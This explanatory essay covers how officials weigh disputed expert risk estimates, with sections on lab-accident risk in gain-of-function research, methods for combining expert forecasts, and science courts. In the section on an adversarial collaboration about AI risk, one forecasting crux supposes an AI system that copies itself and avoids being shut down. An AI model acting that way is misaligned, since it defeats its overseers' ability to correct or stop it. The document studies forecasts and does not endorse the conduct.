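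Gryphon's team found only one set of error measurements made directly in biological laboratories, in a study of animal bites among veterinary technicians in Minnesota. They used error rates from aerospace and nuclear power for most of their estimates. A person putting a needle into an infected animal may make mistakes at a different rate from a reactor operator reading a dial, and nobody had the data to check.

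### Attempts at an absolute figure

Other people drew absolute figures from Gryphon's work anyway. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* took from it a probability of 0.002 to 0.1 percent per year that an accident in this type of American research would cause a global pandemic. It then doubled the figure to include deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four, on the assumption that the United States did a quarter of the world's relevant research, which gave 0.016 to 0.8 percent per year. That range spans a factor of 50, and a government might well respond differently to a pandemic every 125 years than to one every 6,000.

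Lynn Klotz, a biochemist at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, also thought the available accident reports could support an absolute estimate. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2019, he estimated a roughly 20 percent chance that an altered bird flu would escape into the community from at least one of ten laboratories over ten years. His analysis of incident reports agreed with Gryphon's on human error, which he found had caused more than two-thirds of the potential exposures in BSL-3 laboratories.

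Klotz's 20 percent works out to about 0.2 percent per laboratory-year, the same as Lipsitch and Inglesby's infection rate. If each escape had a 5 to 60 percent chance of spreading widely, the ten laboratories would have a 1 to 12 percent chance of causing a pandemic in ten years. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Klotz and Lipsitch and Inglesby all had to rely on the same kind of sparse government records. Klotz showed that an analyst could produce an absolute number from the available reports, but Gryphon was right that the reports were too incomplete for an official to rely on that number.

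### The board's advice and the 2017 review system

The biosecurity board gave its advice in May 2016. It concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function experiments, those likely to produce a pathogen that was both highly contagious and highly virulent, were risky enough to need extra oversight. It recommended that experts from several fields review proposals for such experiments before the government funded them. It also recommended a national database of laboratory accidents and near misses, partly at Gryphon's urging.

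This advice narrowed the dispute, because critics no longer had to oppose a whole field and its defenders could accept that a few projects needed special treatment. But it did not include an estimate of how likely an accident was. Selgelid had also warned against looking for a sharp line between acceptable and unacceptable experiments. He proposed judging projects by degree on eight considerations, including how well decisions reflected the public's values and willingness to take risks.

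In January 2017 the White House told agencies how to set up such reviews. The Department of Health and Human Services adopted its version that December, and the NIH lifted the pause the same day, a little over three years after it began.

In 2019 the journal *Science* reported that the department's reviewers had approved new work by both Fouchier and Kawaoka without announcing it. The department had not published the reviewers' names or reasons, so outsiders could not tell whether the reviewers had accepted Fouchier's estimate, made their own, or thought the benefits justified a higher risk.

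### Why nobody collected the missing data

The pause was an opportunity to find out how often laboratory accidents happen. People could have measured this, unlike the answer to Weinberg's question about 8 billion mice. Ritterson and Casagrande described several reasons why it had not been measured.

Institutions were reluctant to share accident reports because they could not control how others would use them, and *USA Today* had been publishing critical articles about laboratory accidents. They also had no standard definition of an accident, so a laboratory that reported every dropped tube might look more dangerous than one that reported only infections. The United States had several partial reporting systems, but no one seemed to know how many high-containment laboratories were operating.

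Aviation had faced a similar problem. In 1974 a TWA airliner crashed near Washington, killing 92 people, a few weeks after a United Airlines flight nearly crashed for the same reason. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration then created a system in which people could report mistakes without blame. Accident rates later fell to about a third of their level in the early 1970s, although better aircraft and training probably contributed too.

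Money was a smaller obstacle. Ritterson and Casagrande thought $5 million a year, about a tenth of 1 percent of the infectious disease institute's budget, would make a large difference. But biology had no equivalent of the agencies that investigate transport accidents, so collecting the data was nobody's main job. The White House guidance of January 2017 did not adopt the board's proposal for a database. Officials also did not make the end of the pause depend on having one, so scientists who wanted to resume their experiments lost their best incentive to help build it.

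### From the 2024 policy to the 2025 order

The COVID-19 pandemic and concern about American-funded experiments on bat viruses in Wuhan, China, revived the issue. In May 2024 the Biden administration issued a policy requiring special review for more experiments, though it was narrower than a proposal from the year before, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024).

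People on both sides liked much of the new policy. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in *The New York Times* that Lipsitch gave it an A minus and found it much clearer than the old guidance, but was disappointed that the public would learn so little about the projects under review. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins University, also welcomed it but said its success would depend on how officials interpreted it.

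On May 5, 2025, the day before that policy was due to take effect, President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing officials to replace it and to suspend "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported, while other researchers feared that its vague wording would stop useful, low-risk work.

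According to a University of Maine summary, the NIH announced in June that it would end support for such research in "countries of concern" and in countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend it everywhere else. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, reports that the suspension affected 40 projects. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. These tuberculosis projects were very different from the experiments that started the argument in 2011.

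The government then missed its own deadline for a new policy. Reason (2025) reported that some supporters of a ban had begun to doubt that one was coming, including Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers University geneticist who had briefly advised the NIH on the drafts.

### The 2026 ban

The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated July 20, 2026. It bars federal funding for research on a biological agent that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

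- making the agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms built from reversed versions of life's usual molecules
- weakening immunity or the effect of vaccines against it
- making it resist treatment or escape detection
- making it more stable or more contagious
- changing which species or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

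The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that hospitals cannot handle. A project that might fall under the ban can still receive money if an independent review body first finds that it does not. Purely computational work is allowed unless it involves a foreign entity of concern, but a White House group will monitor how AI is used in biology, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

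Under the ban, reviewers have to judge whether an experiment would produce a more dangerous agent and how much harm that agent could do. They do not have to estimate how often laboratories have accidents, so they largely avoid the question that divided Fouchier from Lipsitch and Inglesby. Experiments like the 2011 ferret studies would almost certainly be ineligible, even in a laboratory as safe as Fouchier believed his to be.

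The policy also puts more of the burden of proof on researchers. They must certify in writing whether a proposal falls into a restricted category, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the proposals certified as unrestricted. Violators can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The review body must name its members and report on its recommendations every year, which should make its decisions easier to follow than those of the 2017 reviewers.

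In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the NIH's director described the policy as the first explicit prohibition on research that could endanger American lives. According to a web page from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, the policy replaced several complex and subjective rules with "a single, clear standard".

Lipsitch disagreed that it was clear. He thought officials might apply it in ways that ranged "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to a report excerpted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The text supports his view. It defines the banned research as having risks that its benefits cannot justify, but under a footnote to the definition, officials should weigh the benefits of research that contributes to vaccines and treatments.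 Officials could therefore cite the definition to stop a project or the footnote to approve it.

Gronvall, who had welcomed the 2024 rules, thought the new policy was meant to discourage all research on infectious diseases. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM 2026) said that ending some of the listed work would make it harder for the country to respond to outbreaks. *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Martonicz 2026) reports the same worry among infectious disease experts. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, told the University of Minnesota news service CIDRAP that the government should pay for safer facilities and better training instead of prohibiting research.

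Segal's proposal would reduce the risk from mistakes, which Gryphon had found to be the main danger. But nobody can say by how much without the missing accident data, so it is hard to tell whether training would adequately replace a ban.

### Was the ban in effect by November 2026?

Agencies had until October 18 to create the review body and until November 17 to issue guidance to institutions. NIH's notice to researchers, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), said that projects already flagged as potentially dangerous would stay paused until both were in place.

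They were still paused shortly before the second deadline. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes with entries up to November 16, still placed the policy under future changes, with advice to researchers to watch for guidance. It is unclear whether the agencies met the November 17 deadline. The policy's opening pages give them 180 days for their guidance, not 120, so they could claim to have until January 16, 2027. In mid-November, the 2025 suspension was therefore still blocking most of the research that the new ban was meant to stop.

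### Resolved or only decided?

Officials changed the rules in 2014, 2017, 2024, 2025 and 2026, but none of these changes followed from a better estimate of the risk. Fouchier's estimate and Lipsitch and Inglesby's are about as far apart as they were in 2015. People made real progress in agreeing that a small group of experiments deserves more scrutiny than the rest, but they still disagree about which experiments belong in that group.

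Later events have not shown who was right. There is no confirmed case of a gain-of-function experiment causing a pandemic, but even at Lipsitch and Inglesby's highest estimate of the risk, ten laboratories doing such work for ten years would have had a 90 percent chance of not causing one. The origin of COVID-19 is disputed. Proof that it came from a laboratory would be strong evidence against very low estimates of the risk from laboratories in general, though Fouchier could still argue that his own laboratory was safer.

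Measurement could still help resolve part of the dispute. The United States had 1,362 BSL-3 laboratories in 2008. If workers in all of them became infected at Lipsitch and Inglesby's rate of 0.2 percent per laboratory-year, a complete register of infections would record about 14 in five years. At a tenth of that rate, it would record one or two. A register could not confirm a figure as low as Fouchier's, but his calculation depends heavily on whether safeguards usually fail separately or together, and a register that included near misses could show which is the case.

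The NIH proposed a step in this direction in August 2026. Its current rules, described in *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, require institutions to report significant accidents in work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. The draft would extend reporting to natural disease agents and require a standard form (NIH 2026). Institutions would have to report every incident at the two highest containment levels, including potential exposures. The draft would still apply only to institutions that the NIH supports, and the agency had not adopted it by mid-November.

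## Structured ways of combining expert estimates

When nobody has the data to settle a dispute, as with laboratory accidents, an official may have little evidence except the experts' estimates. The official can average them, but the result depends heavily on the kind of average. Since the 1980s, engineers, statisticians and forecasters have developed more careful methods of expert elicitation, which means getting probability estimates from specialists and combining them. People have used these methods to estimate risks from earthquakes, volcanoes and, most recently, artificial intelligence.

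### Choosing an average

Suppose one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 100,000, the two figures that Feynman heard about the space shuttle. The arithmetic mean is about 1 in 200, while the geometric mean, the square root of their product, is about 1 in 3,200. An official can change the estimated risk by a factor of about 16 by choosing one rule over the other.

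The choice of average matters even more on a larger panel. If one expert says 1 in 100 and nine say 1 in 100,000, the arithmetic mean is about 1 in 990, the geometric mean is about 1 in 50,000, and the median (the middle estimate) is 1 in 100,000. The arithmetic mean is close to a tenth of the highest estimate, and would hardly change if the other nine experts all lowered theirs. The geometric mean is instead sensitive to very low estimates, and a single estimate of zero makes it zero.

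The arithmetic and geometric means suit different reasons for disagreement. If one expert has the right model and the official has no idea which one, the arithmetic mean is correct, by the same reasoning as the formula for argument error. The geometric mean is better if both experts are making rough guesses at the same quantity and each is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. An official should therefore find out why the experts disagree before averaging their estimates.

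### Two studies of the same reactor sites

In 1982 the US Geological Survey advised the NRC that a large earthquake, like the one that struck Charleston, South Carolina, in 1886, might happen elsewhere along the eastern seaboard. The NRC paid Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to estimate the earthquake hazard at 69 nuclear plant sites east of the Rocky Mountains. It also encouraged the nuclear industry to conduct its own study, and a group of utilities hired the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), whose study covered 56 of the same sites.

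Both groups published their results by 1989. They ranked the sites in roughly the same order, but Livermore's estimates of the hazard were consistently higher. A National Research Council review panel reported that the means differed by orders of magnitude. *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) reports that the medians were much closer. Livermore's experts had given wider ranges of uncertainty, and the highest values in those ranges dominated the arithmetic mean.

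A 1987 comparison found several technical differences. For example, Livermore had corrected for local ground conditions, unlike EPRI. But these differences did not explain why competent scientists with much the same data had made such different choices. Livermore's researchers later concluded that the main cause was how they had questioned their experts.

Seismologists often describe how frequently earthquakes occur in a region with the formula

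log N = a − b × m

where N is the number of earthquakes per year of magnitude m or more. Livermore had sent its experts questionnaires asking for a, b and the uncertainty in each. Suppose an expert's best guesses were a = 3 and b = 1. These imply one earthquake of magnitude 4 or more every 10 years, and one of magnitude 7 or more every 10,000 years. The expert might also think that a could be as high as 3.5 and b as low as 0.8. Together, those values would make magnitude 7 earthquakes about 80 times more common.

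But those values would also imply two earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more every year, 20 times the original rate, and people would have noticed. If b is 0.8, then a must be about 2.2 to match the record of small earthquakes, and large ones are only four times as common as in the best guess. By asking about a and b separately, Livermore had allowed combinations that the experts would have rejected if they had seen what they implied about earthquake rates.

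In 1992 Livermore interviewed the experts individually, asked how many earthquakes they expected at two magnitudes, and checked their answers against the historical record. Sobel reported in *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites* that every expert's uncertainty shrank but their preferred earthquake rates changed little. The mean hazard of strong shaking (a fifth of the acceleration of gravity) fell by a factor of 5 to 30. The new earthquake rates accounted for a factor of about 5, and revised estimates of how the ground would shake accounted for the rest.

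The two studies' estimates now agreed to within small factors. The experts had barely changed their minds about how often earthquakes happen, so much of the apparent scientific dispute had come from a badly designed questionnaire. The agreement does not prove either study right, since large earthquakes in the eastern United States are too rare for anyone to check the estimates against them.

### The seismic committee's method

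The NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee in 1993. Its chairman was Robert Budnitz, who had served on the Lewis review of the reactor safety study. Some sponsors wanted the committee to reconcile the two earthquake studies, but the members decided it would be more useful to recommend a better method. They concluded from these and other studies that large differences between results usually came from procedure, not earth science.

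The committee thought that earlier studies had confused several jobs that experts can do. A *proponent* argues for a particular model, while an *evaluator* judges all the models, including rival ones. An *integrator*, usually a team of two or three people, combines the evaluators' judgments and takes responsibility for the result. For the most important and contentious questions, the committee recommended the following steps:

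1. Proponents present their models, and the others question them.
2. Each member of an expert panel, acting as an evaluator, weighs the models and gives an estimate with a range of uncertainty.
3. Each member then estimates how the whole community of informed scientists would divide its belief among the possibilities.
4. The integrators combine these answers, show the panel the result, and revise it after hearing objections.

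Experts can reach a consensus without agreeing on the science. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1998), in *Use of Technical Expert Panels*, distinguished four kinds of consensus, from agreement on a single model to agreement that a spread of estimates fairly represents the scientific community. They aimed for the last kind because it is the easiest to reach honestly. At one of their trial workshops, experts disagreed about which single model of ground shaking to use, but gave very similar answers when they could divide their confidence among several models.

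Step 3 also helps with experts who hold extreme views. In one earlier study, an expert was certain that earthquakes of the highest possible intensity would strike throughout the northeastern United States. On a panel of five, equal weighting would have given this view a fifth of the total weight. But if even this expert agreed that only one specialist in a hundred would take it seriously, the integrators could give it a weight of 1 in 100. For example, if one expert estimates a probability of 1 in 100 and the other four estimate 1 in 100,000, the arithmetic mean is about 1 in 500 with equal weights, but about 1 in 9,100 if the high estimate gets a weight of 1 in 100.

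This solution seems risky when a danger is new, because only a few people may notice it at first. The committee's definition of an outlier gives some protection, since it covers only experts who cannot support their view with data or reasoning that the rest of the panel finds solid. A dissenter with a good argument should keep full weight, but the other experts decide whether the argument is good.

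The committee wanted to weight the panel's members equally as evaluators where possible. Equal weighting makes sense in theory if the experts are equally well informed and either fully independent or about equally dependent on one another. Specialists in a small field are never fully independent, so the committee chose to make them share all their data and reasoning. Sharing makes each estimate better informed, but it also makes agreement among the experts weaker evidence, for the reason Goldman gave.

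The National Research Council panel liked the method but warned that the full version was expensive, and doubted that experts could judge what their whole community thought. A more basic limit is that a faithful summary of scientific opinion repeats any mistake that most of the scientists share. The committee said it wanted a result that would remain stable for five to ten years unless important new information appeared, which is useful to someone designing a power plant but doesn't make the estimate correct.

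Regulators adopted the approach anyway. Analysts soon used it to study the volcanic hazard at a site in Nevada, and many earthquake studies followed. The NRC published new instructions in *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (Ake, Munson and colleagues, 2018).

### Cooke's test for experts

The mathematician Roger Cooke, then at Delft University of Technology, took a different approach in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*, weighting experts' estimates by how well they answered test questions. An analyst asks each expert about ten or more quantities in their field whose true values the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, the expert gives a low value they think it has a 5 percent chance of falling below, a median estimate, and a high value they think it has a 5 percent chance of exceeding.

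These numbers divide the possible answers into four bands. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5 percent of the true values should fall in the lowest band, 45 percent in each of the middle two, and 5 percent in the highest. The analyst measures the mismatch between these expected shares, p, and the shares that actually occurred, s:

mismatch = sum over the four bands of s × ln(s ÷ p)

The *calibration score* is approximately the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by chance. The analyst finds it by multiplying the mismatch by twice the number of questions and looking up the result in a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

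Experts could get good calibration scores by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke added an *information score* that is higher for narrower ones. It uses the same formula but compares the probabilities the expert assigned to the four bands with the share of the plausible scale that each band covers. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if their calibration score is below a cut-off.

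Suppose three experts each answer ten questions on a scale from 0 to 100, and the cut-off is 0.05. For simplicity, each expert gives every range the same width and centers it on 50.

| Expert | True values in the four bands | Calibration score | Usual range | Information score | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 0.68 | 40 to 60 | 1.15 | 86% |
| B | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 48 to 52 | 2.58 | 0 |
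| C | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 20 to 80 | 0.23 | 14% |

Expert A's mismatch is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.45) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05), or about 0.075. Multiplying this by 20 gives 1.5, which corresponds to a score of 0.68. Expert B sounded the most precise, but six of the ten true values fell outside B's ranges, when only one should have. Expert C was well calibrated but vague.

The analyst then asks the experts about the danger itself. If expert A puts the chance of a dam failing at 10 percent, B at 60 percent and C at 20 percent, equal weights give 30 percent, while Cooke's weights give about 11 percent. The analyst usually sets the cut-off score, below which an expert gets no weight, at the level that gives the combined forecast the best score on the test questions.

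### Does weighting by performance work?

In a 2017 paper, Abigail Colson and Cooke examined 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 32 of them, but this was an easy test because the same questions were used to set the weights and to score the forecasts. When Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80 percent of the questions and scored the combined forecasts on the rest, Cooke's weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, there would be only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of a result that favorable. The decision analyst Robert Clemen had earlier run a test on questions not used to set the weights, and Cooke's weights did better in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily have been luck.

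On held-out questions, Cooke's weights produced forecasts with about twice the information score of equal weights, but the forecasts were somewhat less well calibrated. An engineer choosing a pump might accept this trade-off, but someone worried about a catastrophe might not, because the danger usually lies at the edge of the forecast range, and a range that is too narrow may leave it out.

A more serious objection is that the test questions may not resemble the catastrophe. A seismologist who knows how often small earthquakes occur may be no better than anyone else at judging whether a very large one is possible. Holding back some of the questions doesn't solve this problem, because those questions also concern events ordinary enough for someone to know the answer. The test seems more useful for finding bad judges than good ones. An expert who was far too confident about ten checkable facts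 in their own field probably deserves less trust about an uncheckable one, but passing the test is much weaker evidence that an expert can predict a disaster.

### An adversarial collaboration on AI

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one on AI in April and May 2023, following its 2022 tournament, in which the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. The institute published the results in March 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues summarized in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

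The 22 participants formed two equal groups. The "concerned" group were all specialists in AI or related risks, while most of the "skeptics" were superforecasters. Over two months, they read background material, debated online and in calls, and estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or an unrecoverable collapse) by 2100. The concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent and the skeptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, so the medians still differed by a factor of more than 150.

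Lack of effort or understanding does not seem to explain the disagreement between the two groups. The participants spent dozens of hours on the project, and each group could summarize the other's arguments well. So the organizers looked for questions central to the disagreement that would be settled by 2030, and asked the participants how likely each answer was and how it would affect their view of the risk.

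One of the best cruxes was whether an independent testing group would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The organizers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5 percent of the 20-percentage-point gap, or roughly 1 point.

Resolving a good crux can even widen a disagreement. Suppose evidence of this dangerous ability would raise a concerned person's estimate from 20 to 26 percent and a skeptic's from 0.1 to 1 percent. Both responses would be sensible, and the skeptic's estimate would change by a much larger factor, but the gap between them would grow from 19.9 to 25 percentage points. The gap would narrow mainly if testers looked for the ability for years and did not find it, because the concerned person would then worry less.

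The groups also estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being within 1,000 years. Their medians were much closer on this question, at 40 percent for the concerned group and 30 percent for the skeptics. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlighted this as a sign that even some skeptics see a real chance of catastrophe. Part of the dispute therefore seems to be about how quickly AI will change the world, though this question also covered less severe outcomes than the first question did.

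The rest of the disagreement seems to come from broader differences in outlook. The skeptics expected slow change and wanted strong evidence for an extraordinary claim, while the concerned group put more weight on theoretical arguments about what very capable systems would do. This is partly a disagreement about the burden of proof, so more facts about AI might not resolve it. The collaboration failed to bring the estimates together, but it gave officials a list of observations that each side had said in advance would change its mind, which an average would have hidden.

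### How forecasts of AI progress fared

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked some of the 2022 tournament's forecasts and reported that both the superforecasters and the specialists had underestimated how fast AI would improve. The tournament had asked about three benchmarks and about when an AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. AI systems reached that score in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance of happening by 2025, and the specialists 8.6 percent. Across the four questions, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and the specialists 24.6 percent.

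In another of the institute's studies, biosecurity experts estimated a 0.3 percent chance per year of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people. They thought this would rise to 1.5 percent if an AI could match a team of expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, but most did not expect this before 2030. In 2025, the institute had existing models tested and found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached that level. By their own reasoning, the experts should then have raised their estimates fivefold. They also thought that safeguards on AI models and checks on orders for synthetic DNA could bring the risk back down to about 0.4 percent.

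Later in 2025 the institute published the first results from a panel of more than 300 experts who repeatedly forecast AI progress. On average, they gave a 23 percent chance that progress by 2030 would match a "rapid" scenario, in which AI outperforms any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. They gave a slow scenario a 28 percent chance. The experts had to choose among three scenarios, so these figures partly depend on how the institute described each one.

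These results show how much Cooke's method depends on the choice of test questions. If an analyst weighted the tournament's participants by how accurately they forecast AI progress, the specialists would count for more and the combined estimate of AI risk would rise. But across all the resolved questions, accuracy had almost no correlation with views about long-term risk, so a test using all of them would change the estimate little. AI progress is clearly more relevant than most of the other topics, but someone who correctly predicts how capable AI will become may still misjudge whether people will be able to control it.

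### The objection to using AI risk probabilities

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think governments should not use these estimates at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they consider three ways a forecaster could try to justify a figure to someone who doubts it.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to estimate the risk of extinction caused by AI. The first is to count similar events, as an insurer does with car accidents, but they argue that nothing in the past is similar enough. The second is to calculate the risk from a reliable theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to estimate how often large ones occur. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological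 progress and how governments will respond to it. The only remaining method is the forecaster's own judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers."

They also argue that a good track record cannot justify trusting these numbers, because scoring rules barely penalize forecasters who overestimate rare events. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never gives an estimate below 1 percent. If the two answered different sets of questions, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the more accurate one would score higher under a common scoring rule. The same rule heavily penalizes giving a tiny probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has reason to estimate high.

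The calculation is correct, but the figure of 100 million depends on assuming that the two forecasters answer different questions, and that only about 1 in 100 of those questions concerns an event rare enough for their answers to differ. If both forecast the same rare events, about 1,000 questions would be enough. A simpler check is to take 300 unrelated events that someone has given a 1 percent chance each and see whether any of them happen. If the estimates are right, there is only about a 5 percent chance that none will. Researchers could therefore detect a general habit of exaggerating rare dangers, although Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that this would not show who is right about AI.

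Narayanan and Kapoor have other reasons to suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. If officials must trust someone, they would prefer the superforecasters, because earlier research found that specialists often forecast worse. The tournament's results on AI progress count against this preference, since the specialists did better there. Both groups expected too little progress, which makes a general bias toward exaggeration less likely, although underestimating progress is not the same as underestimating the danger.

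Critics of using combined forecasts to justify restrictions make their strongest argument about legitimacy. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation, and that a median forecast of 3 percent is not an explanation. They therefore think advocates of restrictions must answer concerns that their risk estimates are too high, while the critics themselves set aside reasons the estimates might be too low. They want governments to choose policies that would help on balance even if the risk is negligible.

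A reader of the essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident in their claims that restricting AI is unnecessary and that it is likely to make the danger worse. The reader thought governments should also check that their policies would help if the risk were high. This seems right, because a policy chosen to work well when the risk is negligible may be far too weak if the concerned group is correct. The argument resembles Friedman's reply to people who decline to state a probability.

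Another reader pointed out that an estimate of AI risk depends on what people will do about it, and forecasters on either side rarely say what they assume. Someone who expects strong safeguards may give a low estimate, which would no longer hold if officials took it as a reason to drop the safeguards. Officials could avoid some of this confusion by asking for two estimates, one without a proposed policy and one with it. The biosecurity study did this, and its estimates of 1.5 and 0.4 percent are more useful for choosing a policy than a single figure, even if both are only rough guesses.

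## Adversarial hearings: science courts, rival teams and lawsuits

Officials can learn little from a combined estimate about why the experts disagree. To test the experts' reasons, they can have the two sides argue against each other, as lawyers do at a trial. Each side has a strong motive to find mistakes in the other's case. But the participants are also trying to win, and the result depends heavily on who chooses them and who makes the final decision.

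### Kantrowitz's science court

In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed an "Institution for Scientific Judgment" in the journal *Science*. It would help with what he called mixed decisions, which combine unsettled science with politics or morality and cannot wait until scientists agree. Jurs (2010), in *Science Court*, says that Kantrowitz distrusted advisory committees because their members often had preconceived ideas and did not answer to the public. Kantrowitz wanted to separate the scientific questions from the political ones and the judges from the advocates, and to publish the results. In 1975 he added cross-examination to the proposal.

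The following year a White House task force chaired by Kantrowitz turned the idea into a procedure:

1. Groups with an interest in the dispute apply to argue each side, and the court chooses advocates from among them, much as an agency chooses contractors.
2. The advocates list the relevant facts they agree on and those they dispute.
3. They cross-examine each other before a panel of scientists.
4. The judges publish the agreed facts, their findings on the disputed ones, and the questions on which nobody has enough evidence for a finding.

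Kantrowitz wanted judges who worked outside the disputed field, and so were less likely to have made up their minds, but close enough to it to follow the argument. They would rule only on facts. In 1973 the sociologist Allan Mazur, who had proposed a similar procedure and served on the task force, gave the example of radiation. The judges might decide whether a certain dose would cause a certain number of cancers, but they had no special wisdom about how many cancers to accept in return for electricity.

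The main argument for the science court was that its judges could assess evidence that a lay official could not. Goldman's layperson can notice that one expert has answered every objection, but a chemist or physicist on the panel could often tell whether the answers were sound. The official would also receive the science separately from the advocates' policy views, unlike Truman, whose advisers had combined physics, strategy and morality in one report.

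### Can a court rule only on facts?

Critics attacked nearly every part of the plan. Some thought that anyone competent to judge a technical dispute would already have firm opinions about it. Others argued that trials reward winning more than finding the truth, or that people would treat a ruling as final and forget its caveats. Journalists had nicknamed the institution the "science court", and critics soon warned of a supreme court of science that could silence dissenters.

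The most persistent objection was that nobody can cleanly separate facts from values. The physicist Barry Casper argued that choosing which factual questions matter is usually a political judgment. For example, a court asked whether scientists had shown that low doses of radiation cause cancer might correctly answer no, which would help the nuclear industry. If it were asked instead whether they had shown that such doses are safe, it might also correctly answer no, which would help the industry's opponents.

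Kantrowitz was still defending the separation of facts from values in 1994. Field (1995), in *Which Scientist Do You Believe?*, reports his reply that people could separate the two better if they tried, and that failing to try let scientists and policymakers pass off other aims as expertise. Mazur (1993), in *The Science Court*, gave a more practical answer. He accepted that values influence all discussion to some degree, and wanted to remove only those that led people who favored different policies to assert different facts. In his experience this was easy: people could ask whether the chemicals that leaked at Love Canal, a polluted neighborhood in New York State, had made residents ill without discussing what the government should do for them.

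Mazur's answer shows that a court can state factual questions neutrally, but Casper's point about choosing which questions to ask is still valid. Publishing the answers to both radiation questions would reduce this problem, and the official would then have to decide openly who bears the burden of proof.

### Why the full version never met

For a few months the plan seemed likely to go ahead. About 250 people discussed it at a meeting in Leesburg, Virginia, in September 1976. The anthropologist Margaret Mead came as the plan's best-known critic but ended up endorsing a trial. By January 1977, 28 scientific organizations supported an experiment. Then Jimmy Carter replaced Gerald Ford as president, and the new administration had other priorities.

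The closest attempt at a science court came in Minnesota, where farmers and other residents were fighting a high-voltage power line. The governor suggested the court early in 1977, and a mediator spent about a year trying to get the residents and the utilities to agree on its terms, but they never did. Supporters of the idea said the attempt came too late in the dispute.

Timing may not have been the only problem. Mazur later noticed that whenever someone proposed such a procedure, only the side losing the policy fight wanted to take part. Field saw something similar in patent disputes, where a party with a weak case has a reason to prefer a judge who does not understand the technology. A voluntary science court therefore has trouble getting both sides to attend. Officials can overcome this only if they can compel attendance or put absent parties at a disadvantage.

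Kantrowitz thought the threat of a hearing had sometimes been enough. By his account, it brought doctors together to discuss routine breast X-rays for women under 50, and professional societies then changed their recommendations. He also said the government had used the procedure to compare designs for fusion reactors. These examples need independent confirmation because he was the science court's chief promoter.

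### Writing down points of agreement

Mazur tried part of the procedure himself in a dispute over whether the electromagnetic fields around power lines harm human health. The leading scientists on each side had testified at the same hearings in New York State, but they had rarely communicated directly in three years of controversy.

Mazur asked Robert Becker and Andrew Marino, who were warning of a hazard, for a list of their factual claims. He sent it to their opponents, who replied that the claims were vague and untestable. Becker and Marino rewrote the list, and the opponents generally thought the new version stated what was in dispute much better. Mazur stopped there because he had wanted to know whether the two sides could isolate the factual questions, and they had.

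Kantrowitz ran a few hearings at Berkeley and Dartmouth on Love Canal and the "Star Wars" missile defense system. From all these trials, Mazur concluded that opposing experts disagree about fewer facts than they think. One side in the power-line dispute had misunderstood the other's position, and some disagreements disappeared when people worded a claim less extremely. The most useful product was usually a long list of agreed facts and a shorter list of disputed ones.

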